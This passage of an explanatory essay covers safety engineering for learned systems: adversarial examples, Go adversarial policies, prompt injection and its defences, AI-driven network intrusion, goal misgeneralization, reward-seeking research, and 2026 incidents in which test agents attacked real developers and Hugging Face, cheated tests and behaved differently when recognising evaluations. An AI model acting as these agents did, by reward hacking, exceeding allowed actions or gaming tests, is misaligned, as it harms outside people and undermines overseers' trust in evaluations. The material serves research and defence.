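If the tip is moving at 1 metre per second and the brakes slow the arm by 5 metres per second every second, the tip must stay at least 10 centimetres from the zone. Before passing on a command, the guard works out every position and speed the arm could reach before the next check. If any of them would violate the condition, the guard brakes the arm instead.

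The arm starts at rest outside the zone, so the condition holds at the start. If it holds at one check, it holds until the next, because the guard passes only commands that preserve it, and braking reduces *d* no faster than it reduces the distance needed to stop. While the condition holds, *d* cannot be negative. This proves that the tip never enters the zone, whatever the learned model does and however many parameters it has.

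Its assumptions are just as easy to list. If worn brakes slow the arm half as fast as the engineers assumed, an arm that starts braking 10 centimetres from the zone will stop 10 centimetres inside it. If the arm picks up a long pipe, the pipe can enter the zone while the tip of the arm stays outside. Engineers have to test for both, but they know what to measure.

Suppose an assistant built on a language model must never mislead its user. To check that every sentence it writes is true, a verifier would need a formal account of everything the assistant could be asked about. Even if every sentence were true, the assistant could still mislead. For example, "Most people take this medicine without problems" may be true but dangerous to a reader with kidney disease.

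A second attempt could follow the form in Ammann's thesis and compare each reply with saying nothing. For every user *u* and every reply *r*,

*P*(*u* holds a false belief after reading *r*) ≤ *P*(*u* holds a false belief without reading *r*)

To calculate either side of this formula, engineers would need a mathematical model of how each person forms beliefs. They would also have to decide which false beliefs count. For example, a reply should pass if it corrects a dangerous mistake about a drug's dose but leaves the reader with a trivial one about the drug's history. Shaw's advice to software engineers applies here: "Don't assume that formal specifications can capture everything you care about."

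Researchers have made progress on narrower properties of language. One set of problems in the verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, includes a network that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, a question European law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The researchers generated many rewordings of each question and used a separate language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. Verifiers then had to prove that the network, which has only about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. Such a proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

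A developer of a medical assistant could prove that every dose the assistant quotes matches an entry in an approved table. The proof would still hold if the assistant said "The usual dose is 500 milligrams" to someone with a condition that makes the drug unsafe at any dose.

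## Can learned systems be made to resist deliberate attack?

A proof covers every input, including any an attacker chooses, whereas a low failure rate still leaves some inputs that fail, and an attacker can search for them. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous reply to one request in a million. Someone who sends it ten requests a day will see such a reply about once in 270 years, but an attacker whose program sends a thousand a second will find one in about 17 minutes on average. If the model answers consistently, the same request will work every time, and the attacker can publish it for others to use.

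Reliability still helps a little. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who guesses blindly will spend *c*/*p* on average to succeed once. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, finding a one-in-a-million failure costs $1,000. If the model failed only once in a billion attempts, finding a failure would cost $1 million, which would deter most people. But attackers rarely guess blindly. If they can see how close each attempt came, they can build on the best ones and succeed far sooner.

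Attacks also make backups, one of the oldest tools of safety engineering, less effective. If two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only one time in a million. But an attacker looks for an input that fools both, and networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. The National Academies committee says redundancy, formal verification and human oversight help protect conventional systems from attack, but systems with learned components will need new defence strategies.

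### Altered pictures

Just over a decade ago, researchers found that they could make image classifiers fail by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. They call such an input an adversarial example. Finding one takes much the same calculation as training. A training algorithm calculates how changing each number in the network would affect the loss, then adjusts the numbers to reduce it. An attacker leaves the network unchanged, calculates how changing each colour value in the picture would affect the loss, and adjusts those values to increase it.

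To measure resistance to attack, researchers replace the ordinary loss on each picture *x*, whose right label is *y*, with the worst loss that an attacker could cause by adding a small change *δ*:

max *L*(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over every *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* at each colour value *i*

Here *h* is the network and *ε* is the largest change allowed. In adversarial training, the algorithm searches for a damaging change *δ* at every step and then adjusts the network to get the altered picture right.

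Learned systems can be made to resist deliberate attack up to a point. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests networks against a standard set of four attack programs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, labels 75.28% of pictures correctly when the attacks may shift each colour value by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand categories, the best result is 62.12%, even though the attacks may shift each value only half as far. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024.

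These figures are upper limits. Unlike a formal proof, a RobustBench score shows only that four particular programs failed to find a successful attack, and a better program could lower the score.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, while the best ordinary network manages 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of that gap comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust network on this test with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was still 7.6 percentage points. A company that sorts holiday photographs would be foolish to accept that loss. The choice is harder for a car's pedestrian detector, because protecting it against rare attacks would make it less reliable on every journey.

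Real attackers also don't have to limit their changes to 8/255 per pixel. The National Academies committee notes that researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers, which change a few parts of a picture a lot and leave the rest unchanged.

### Beating the best Go programs

Image classifiers make mistakes even without an attacker, but much stronger systems can also be fooled. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though it loses to amateurs.

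A Go player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds KataGo's encircling stones in turn. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how KataGo has many chances to save its encircling stones but keeps playing as if it were winning. The attack also works against other superhuman programs, and a human amateur can learn it.

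Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then studied three ways to fix the flaw. They considered Go an unusually easy case for a defender because its rules leave an attacker few options on each turn, the programs are already superhuman, and a person can explain to a beginner how to avoid the trap.

KataGo's developer had already begun adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but when the researchers trained that attacker further against it, the attacker's win rate went from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had. Another attacker learned an unrelated trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and lose a large group as a result.

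The researchers next ran nine rounds of training, each time training a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. The final defender beat nearly all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of their games. Finally, the researchers built a Go program on a different type of network, and the same encircling tactic beat it.

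The defences helped somewhat. When the final defender had much more time to search ahead, the last attacker from the arms race won only 42% of games. But the defenders seem to have learned particular versions of the trap rather than the general idea, which human beginners grasp quickly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who plays strangely. If so, the flaw may come more from how people train Go programs than from neural networks in general.

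The weakness seems to persist. Ke Jie, a Chinese Go champion with eight major titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing dumb, making messy moves that draw the program along until it collapses, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). He said some can win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This is a player's account, not an experiment, but it matches what the researchers found.

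### Instructions hidden in data

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which can send messages, delete files and spend money.

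Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Early sites often built a command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, such as a surname. If the visitor typed SQL instead, the database ran it. Developers can reliably prevent this by having the program send the database a command with a blank in it, then send the visitor's text separately. The database never treats that text as a command.

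A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but this only makes the model less likely to obey those instructions. A defence called StruQ ("structured queries") tries to copy the SQL fix in this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which an attacking program beat StruQ every time. Most of the successful attacks on defences of this type imitated the developer's instructions.

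### Twelve defences under attack

StruQ was one of twelve published defences in that study, whose researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Their programs generated an attack, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again. One used a language model to rewrite promising attempts, and another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks.

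| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions or markers that stress the intended task | Over 95% |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Secret checks (2) | Tests whether the text diverts the model from a task the attacker does not know about | 95% for one, every case for the other |

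Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, 2% of the attacks on a fixed list succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either, so the problem with backups also applies to language models.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. They compared people with the search program on a subset of cases. The program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case.

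The study gave attackers plenty of computing power and gave their search program the filter's confidence in each verdict. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal practice in security, where engineers assume that the attacker knows the design. They tested whether each defence could be beaten, but did not measure what resources a criminal would need to beat it. They accept that filters help stop careless attackers. A bank could reasonably install one, but it could not cite the filter's score on a list of old attacks as evidence that a determined thief would fail.

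Developers have since made some models harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests seeking forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker drew attempts at random from a similar set, the first success would take about 12 tries on average instead of two or three. Twelve is still not many, but OpenAI also monitors behaviour across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a person who keeps trying may lose access before succeeding. The refusal rates come from OpenAI's own tests and do not show how well the model would resist attackers who adapt to it.

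### Limiting what an injection can do

In December 2025, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and it advised developers to reduce the harm that a successful attack can do. Writing about its web-browsing agent the same month, OpenAI said that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

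Both statements concern the model itself, but engineers can still limit what it is able to do, as they would with any component they do not trust. One simple version is Meta's "Rule of Two", also from 2025, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities at once: reading material from strangers, seeing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An email assistant with all three could read a stranger's message, obey an instruction hidden in it and send out the user's private emails. If the assistant can only draft replies, the user has a chance to notice before anything is sent.

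*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a more elaborate system called CaMeL, which recovers some of the separation that makes the SQL fix work. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice and pay it. One language model receives only that request and writes a short program to search the mail for the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model extracts the two values from the invoice but cannot take any action. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks it against rules, such as paying only accounts that the user has approved.

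Text hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, even if it fools the second model, because the model that wrote the program never saw the invoice. The guarantee comes from ordinary code around the models, like the guard on the robot arm. An attacker can still make the second model report a false amount, so the user's protection against that depends on whether somebody has written a rule about amounts.

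On AgentDojo, a standard set of office and banking tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, while the same kind of agent without protection completed 84%. That is a modest loss for an assistant that handles money, but the loss is larger for some requests than others. If the user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the steps depend on the email, so a design that keeps the email away from the planner cannot carry them out without help. The system can ask the user to approve each doubtful step, but people who see many such questions tend to click "yes" without reading them.

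Developers therefore have a workable defence for agents with narrow jobs. They have less protection to offer for agents that can read anything and act on their own judgement, though those abilities are much of what makes agents attractive.

### The falling price of an attacker

All these defences matter more as attacks get cheaper. Skilled human attackers are scarce and expensive, which protects many insecure systems. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the network, named Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in, unlike the institute's earlier ones.

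*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a UK institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test network with a security firm. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

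The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public would face the model's safeguards, and a well-run company might notice an intruder within 15 hours.

Safeguards on the leading models give limited protection if other models catch up, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about four months on one measure and about seven on another. AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one long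 run on a simulated network, whether or not it succeeded, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Zero Energy was a network of conventional computers, so the result is evidence about attackers, not about how well learned systems resist attack. It matters for learned systems because, in the *c*/*p* calculation, a cheaper attempt has the same effect as a less reliable target. In 2025, people still found attacks on language models that automatic search missed. A model that can form hypotheses and build its own tools, as AISI saw the Astra models do, may close that gap.

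Defenders can also use automated attacks, as OpenAI does to find jailbreaks before it releases a model. For conventional software, this could favour the defender in the long run, because a programmer who finds a flaw can often remove it completely. The Go experiments give less reason for optimism about learned systems, because a new attacker still won using little compute even though the defender could train against every attack the researchers had found.

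### Is training itself an adversary?

So far the attackers have been people, or programs that people run. Some researchers think that engineers should design advanced AI as if the AI itself might be the attacker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argues that this requires a "security mindset", a phrase that the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised. Unlike an ordinary engineer, who looks for a way to make a system work, someone with this mindset looks for a way to make it fail and does not trust a design just because nobody has broken it yet.

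The case for applying this to AI is that a sufficiently capable system, unlike a bridge, might be able to understand the tests and restrictions its developers use. If its aims differed from theirs, it could look for ways around these measures. It would then search for the worst case, as an attacker does, rather than fail by chance, so a low failure rate in tests would be weak evidence of safety. Defenders of this view add that a safety method may work today only because the system cannot yet reason about it.

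The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that this confuses computer security with training a model to have good aims. Computer security is pessimistic because intelligent opponents look for flaws, but developers training a model usually face no such opponent. The mathematical rules that govern training do not change to defeat the developers' plans. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and would call for a security mindset, but he says the developers' task is to avoid creating one. He sees no reason to expect habits from computer security to predict which training methods will succeed.

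He also thinks researchers have made great progress on getting models to learn what developers mean. He cites a study of the language model RoBERTa. After training on more text, the model became more likely to learn the grammatical rule behind a set of examples than a superficial pattern that fitted them equally well, whereas an opponent would have chosen whichever of the two did more harm.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that a search can find a loophole without being hostile. Training searches through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. If most programs that score well have the wrong aims, developers must examine their choice of data and rewards as suspiciously as a security engineer would. Both sides can cite the Go attacker. An ordinary training process with no ill will produced it, and it found a flaw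 that years of superhuman play had not exposed, but researchers had set up that process to reward beating KataGo.

Pope has the stronger argument about the training process. An attacker deliberately looks for flaws until one turns up. Training teaches a model to exploit a loophole only when doing so scores better than the intended behaviour or is easier to learn, so developers can make loopholes less common by improving the scoring and the data. They therefore do not need to design every training run for the worst imaginable outcome, as they would if an attacker were controlling the training.

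Pope's argument is less reassuring about the finished system. He and his critics agree that a misaligned AI would call for a security mindset, and developers cannot yet reliably tell from tests whether they have produced a misaligned AI. Until they can, they have good reason to treat training as a learning problem and the trained system as a possible opponent. How likely training is to produce an opponent depends on what aims learned systems acquire.

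## Can engineers control what a learned system comes to pursue?

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores each of a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever tendency produced a high score, including tendencies the developers never thought of. Nobody writes an aim into the model. If two aims lead to the same behaviour in every training task, they earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour one over the other.

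In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained programs with the coin always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The programs could still cross a level competently, but they would miss the coin and run on to the end. They had learned to run right, although the researchers had rewarded them for reaching the coin. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the program typically ignored the coin.

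Training allowed this because it can favour the right aim only through a difference in reward. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end, and off the player's path, in a fraction *q* of the training levels. A program that seeks the coin earns 10 points in every level, while one that runs right earns about 10 × (1 − *q*) on average. The difference is 10*q*, which is zero if the coin is always at the right-hand end. What the program learns then depends on its inductive bias, and running right may be easier to learn than recognising a coin.

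Varying the training levels fixed the problem in CoinRun. When researchers replicating the experiment placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level, the program learned to find them anywhere. But the researchers already knew which two aims to separate. Developers of a language model have to think of a wrong aim before they can design a task that exposes it.

### Why reliability makes a wrong aim worse

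The CoinRun program avoided its enemies skillfully but went to the wrong place. A less skilled program would have hit an obstacle and not got as far. Greater reliability has the same effect on long tasks. If an agent can't correct its mistakes, raising its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing a 100-step plan from 37% to 90%. That helps if the user wanted the plan, but it also makes the agent more than twice as likely to carry out a plan that serves a wrong aim.

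Conventional components don't raise this problem. A thermostat has a target temperature, but a person sets that target and can read it off the dial. A stuck valve won't work around a backup valve, but a capable system with the wrong aim might work around a safeguard, even if all its parts were working normally. Its specification could also be correct, as it was in CoinRun, where only the coin earned points. The closest parallel is a human operator who cuts corners, but engineers can guess a good deal about what another person wants.

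A wrong aim can also come from a faulty reward. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. For example, a coding model may write a program that prints the answers a test expects without doing the calculation. If the grader accepts the program, training makes the model more likely to do the same thing again.

### Learning to please the grader

A language model could do well on nearly every task in reinforcement learning by aiming for whatever the grader will score highly. Researchers call a model with this aim a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that aims to do the task properly, so neither training nor most tests can distinguish the two.

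Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the work. The researchers compared how often each copy broke the promise:

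*P*(breaks promise | grader rewards completion) − *P*(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty)

A model that ignored the grader would not score above zero. The two rates were 87% and 9% for a late version of o3, a difference of 78 percentage points, and 40% and 24% for an early version, a difference of 16. The researchers used training to give the models these beliefs because a model that simply read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

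On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of programming style. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to any document. Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

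The o3 result comes from one company's model, tested before the safety training that a released model would receive, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. An independent researcher tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reward-seeking but does not always do so, and nobody has established which difference between the two models explains the different results.

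Reward-seeking can affect more than test scores. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which found that training in overt reward hacking made models misbehave in unrelated situations too. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. One partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that doing it does not teach disobedience. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a severely misaligned reward-seeker to see how badly it would behave, as Tangermann (2026) describes in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*. This experiment can show what reward-seeking might lead to, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

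Penalising a system when a monitor catches it cheating can backfire by strengthening the cheats that the monitor usually misses. Suppose an undetected cheat scores one point and a detected one loses a point. A crude cheat that the monitor catches 90% of the time averages −0.8, so training removes it, but a subtle cheat caught only 10% of the time averages +0.8, so training strengthens it. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose letting the system learn from the attempts that the monitor flags, but storing those changes in a separate block of numbers, which the developers delete after training. Deleting the block can also remove cheats that the monitor never caught, though the team has tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

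### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training corrected the CoinRun program's aim, but it might also encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 training attempts evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn reward, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward has 1,000. With a hundred kinds of task, the trick has ten chances and the habit still has 1,000. Variety therefore weeds out narrow aims, such as running right, and leaves aims that work on every kind of task. These include both doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards, and the latter earns more reward wherever the grader makes mistakes.

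*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The team tested the framework on different training set-ups and models.

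Training could favour aims other than pleasing the grader. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that several related aims are at least as plausible and that their risks differ. For instance, a model might act as if its aim were to get developers to keep and deploy it, rather than to score well on its current task.

### Cheating that spreads without training

A model's behaviour can also change while its numbers stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

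When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models, worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the mostly rejected cheats also cheated.

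The habit carried over to new problems to a limited extent. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents without that experience. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but no agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Warnings from honest agents considerably reduced the spread of cheating.

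The agents may have copied the cheat because its acceptance seemed to give permission, or because it showed them the only code that passed. Changing only the label changed how many agents copied it, which supports the first explanation. Many agents also copied rejected cheats, which fits the second. A developer who tests one agent by itself can miss how the same model behaves in a team. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't support a ranking of companies.

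### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AISI asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Some models acted against real people and organisations outside the test. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the project's developer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm.

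Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incident on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The model could recognise the harm, so better knowledge alone would probably not have stopped it.

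That same month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the agents' usual restrictions for the evaluation, and Brinsa (2026) writes in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that the "models had not spontaneously developed a political agenda." METR, an independent evaluator of AI, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scoring them, rather than stealing the answers.

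That motive looks a lot like reward-seeking outside the laboratory. But METR had to infer it from what the agents did and wrote, and Anthropic's experience suggests caution about such inferences. In July the company reported three other incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests, and said the models believed those systems were simulated. In September, after a closer look that also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but it interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing. When researchers edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

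Anthropic found no sign that the models in those four incidents pursued any goal beyond the task their users had assigned. They caused harm by pursuing that task while giving little weight to anything else. Leveson's reactor computer also did harm while following its instructions, but it did not spend hours finding its own way to carry them out, as Mythos 5 did.

### When a model recognises the test

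After the July incidents, developers wanted to know whether newer models behaved better. In a simulated version of one incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did such things about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in AISI's replay because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

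A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *d* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *t* when it recognises a test and at rate *m* when it takes the situation for real. Testers will then observe a rate of

*d* × *t* + (1 − *d*) × *m*

A model might misbehave in 10% of real situations and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of all tests. If its successor recognises 99% but is otherwise the same, they will see misbehaviour in 0.1%. The developer could then report a tenfold improvement even though behaviour in real use had not changed. Running more tests would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 0.1%.

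Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model treats a test as a simulation, it may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, as a person might in a video game. Anthropic admits that it is hard to know how worrying the 30% figure is.

Højmark and colleagues also encountered test recognition. When they showed GPT-5.5 the conflict between users and grader directly, it treated the contrast as a test and chose the users' preference. Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably solve this problem either. One of Anthropic's monitors checks the model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

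### Wrong aims or a hot mess?

Not everyone expects the main danger to come from consistent wrong aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by being "a hot mess", taking actions that serve no aim at all. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 500 milligrams, and a model's answers average 530 with a standard deviation of 40. The squared bias is 30² = 900 and the variance is 40² = 1,600, so variance makes up 64% of their sum. The researchers call this share the model's incoherence.

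Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times per question, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent and sometimes less. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

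Established safety engineering would then face a more familiar problem, because backups and averaging help against random errors. In the study, combining several answers did reduce incoherence. But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If a better model cut the squared bias in the drug example from 900 to 100 and the variance from 1,600 to 900, its incoherence would rise from 64% to 90%. Averaging would also leave the remaining bias unchanged, and that bias may cause the worst harm.

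The study needed tasks with a known right answer and used models from 2025, so it did not test what a much more capable agent would do with days to work and something to gain by cheating. Anthropic's four incidents are closer to that situation. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models kept to their assigned task, sometimes to other people's detriment. The results looked like accidents, but the models had behaved quite coherently. Hägele and colleagues would take such cases seriously, since they argue that their findings make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

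### Repairing failures that developers can measure

If training produces bad tendencies, more training might remove them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try this on ten failures that have public tests, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring.

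The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by training the model for a single test.

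The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers could not. In an early trial on a much stronger model, an agent improved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

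Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive a long run of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the setting in which the o3 study found that reward-seeking grew. The method also needs a good test for each failure, so it can't fix a failure that nobody has noticed or that a model hides from testers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that because much alignment research is hard to judge, automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents spot. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align.

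The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the reported results came from these attempts. But the researchers say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring.

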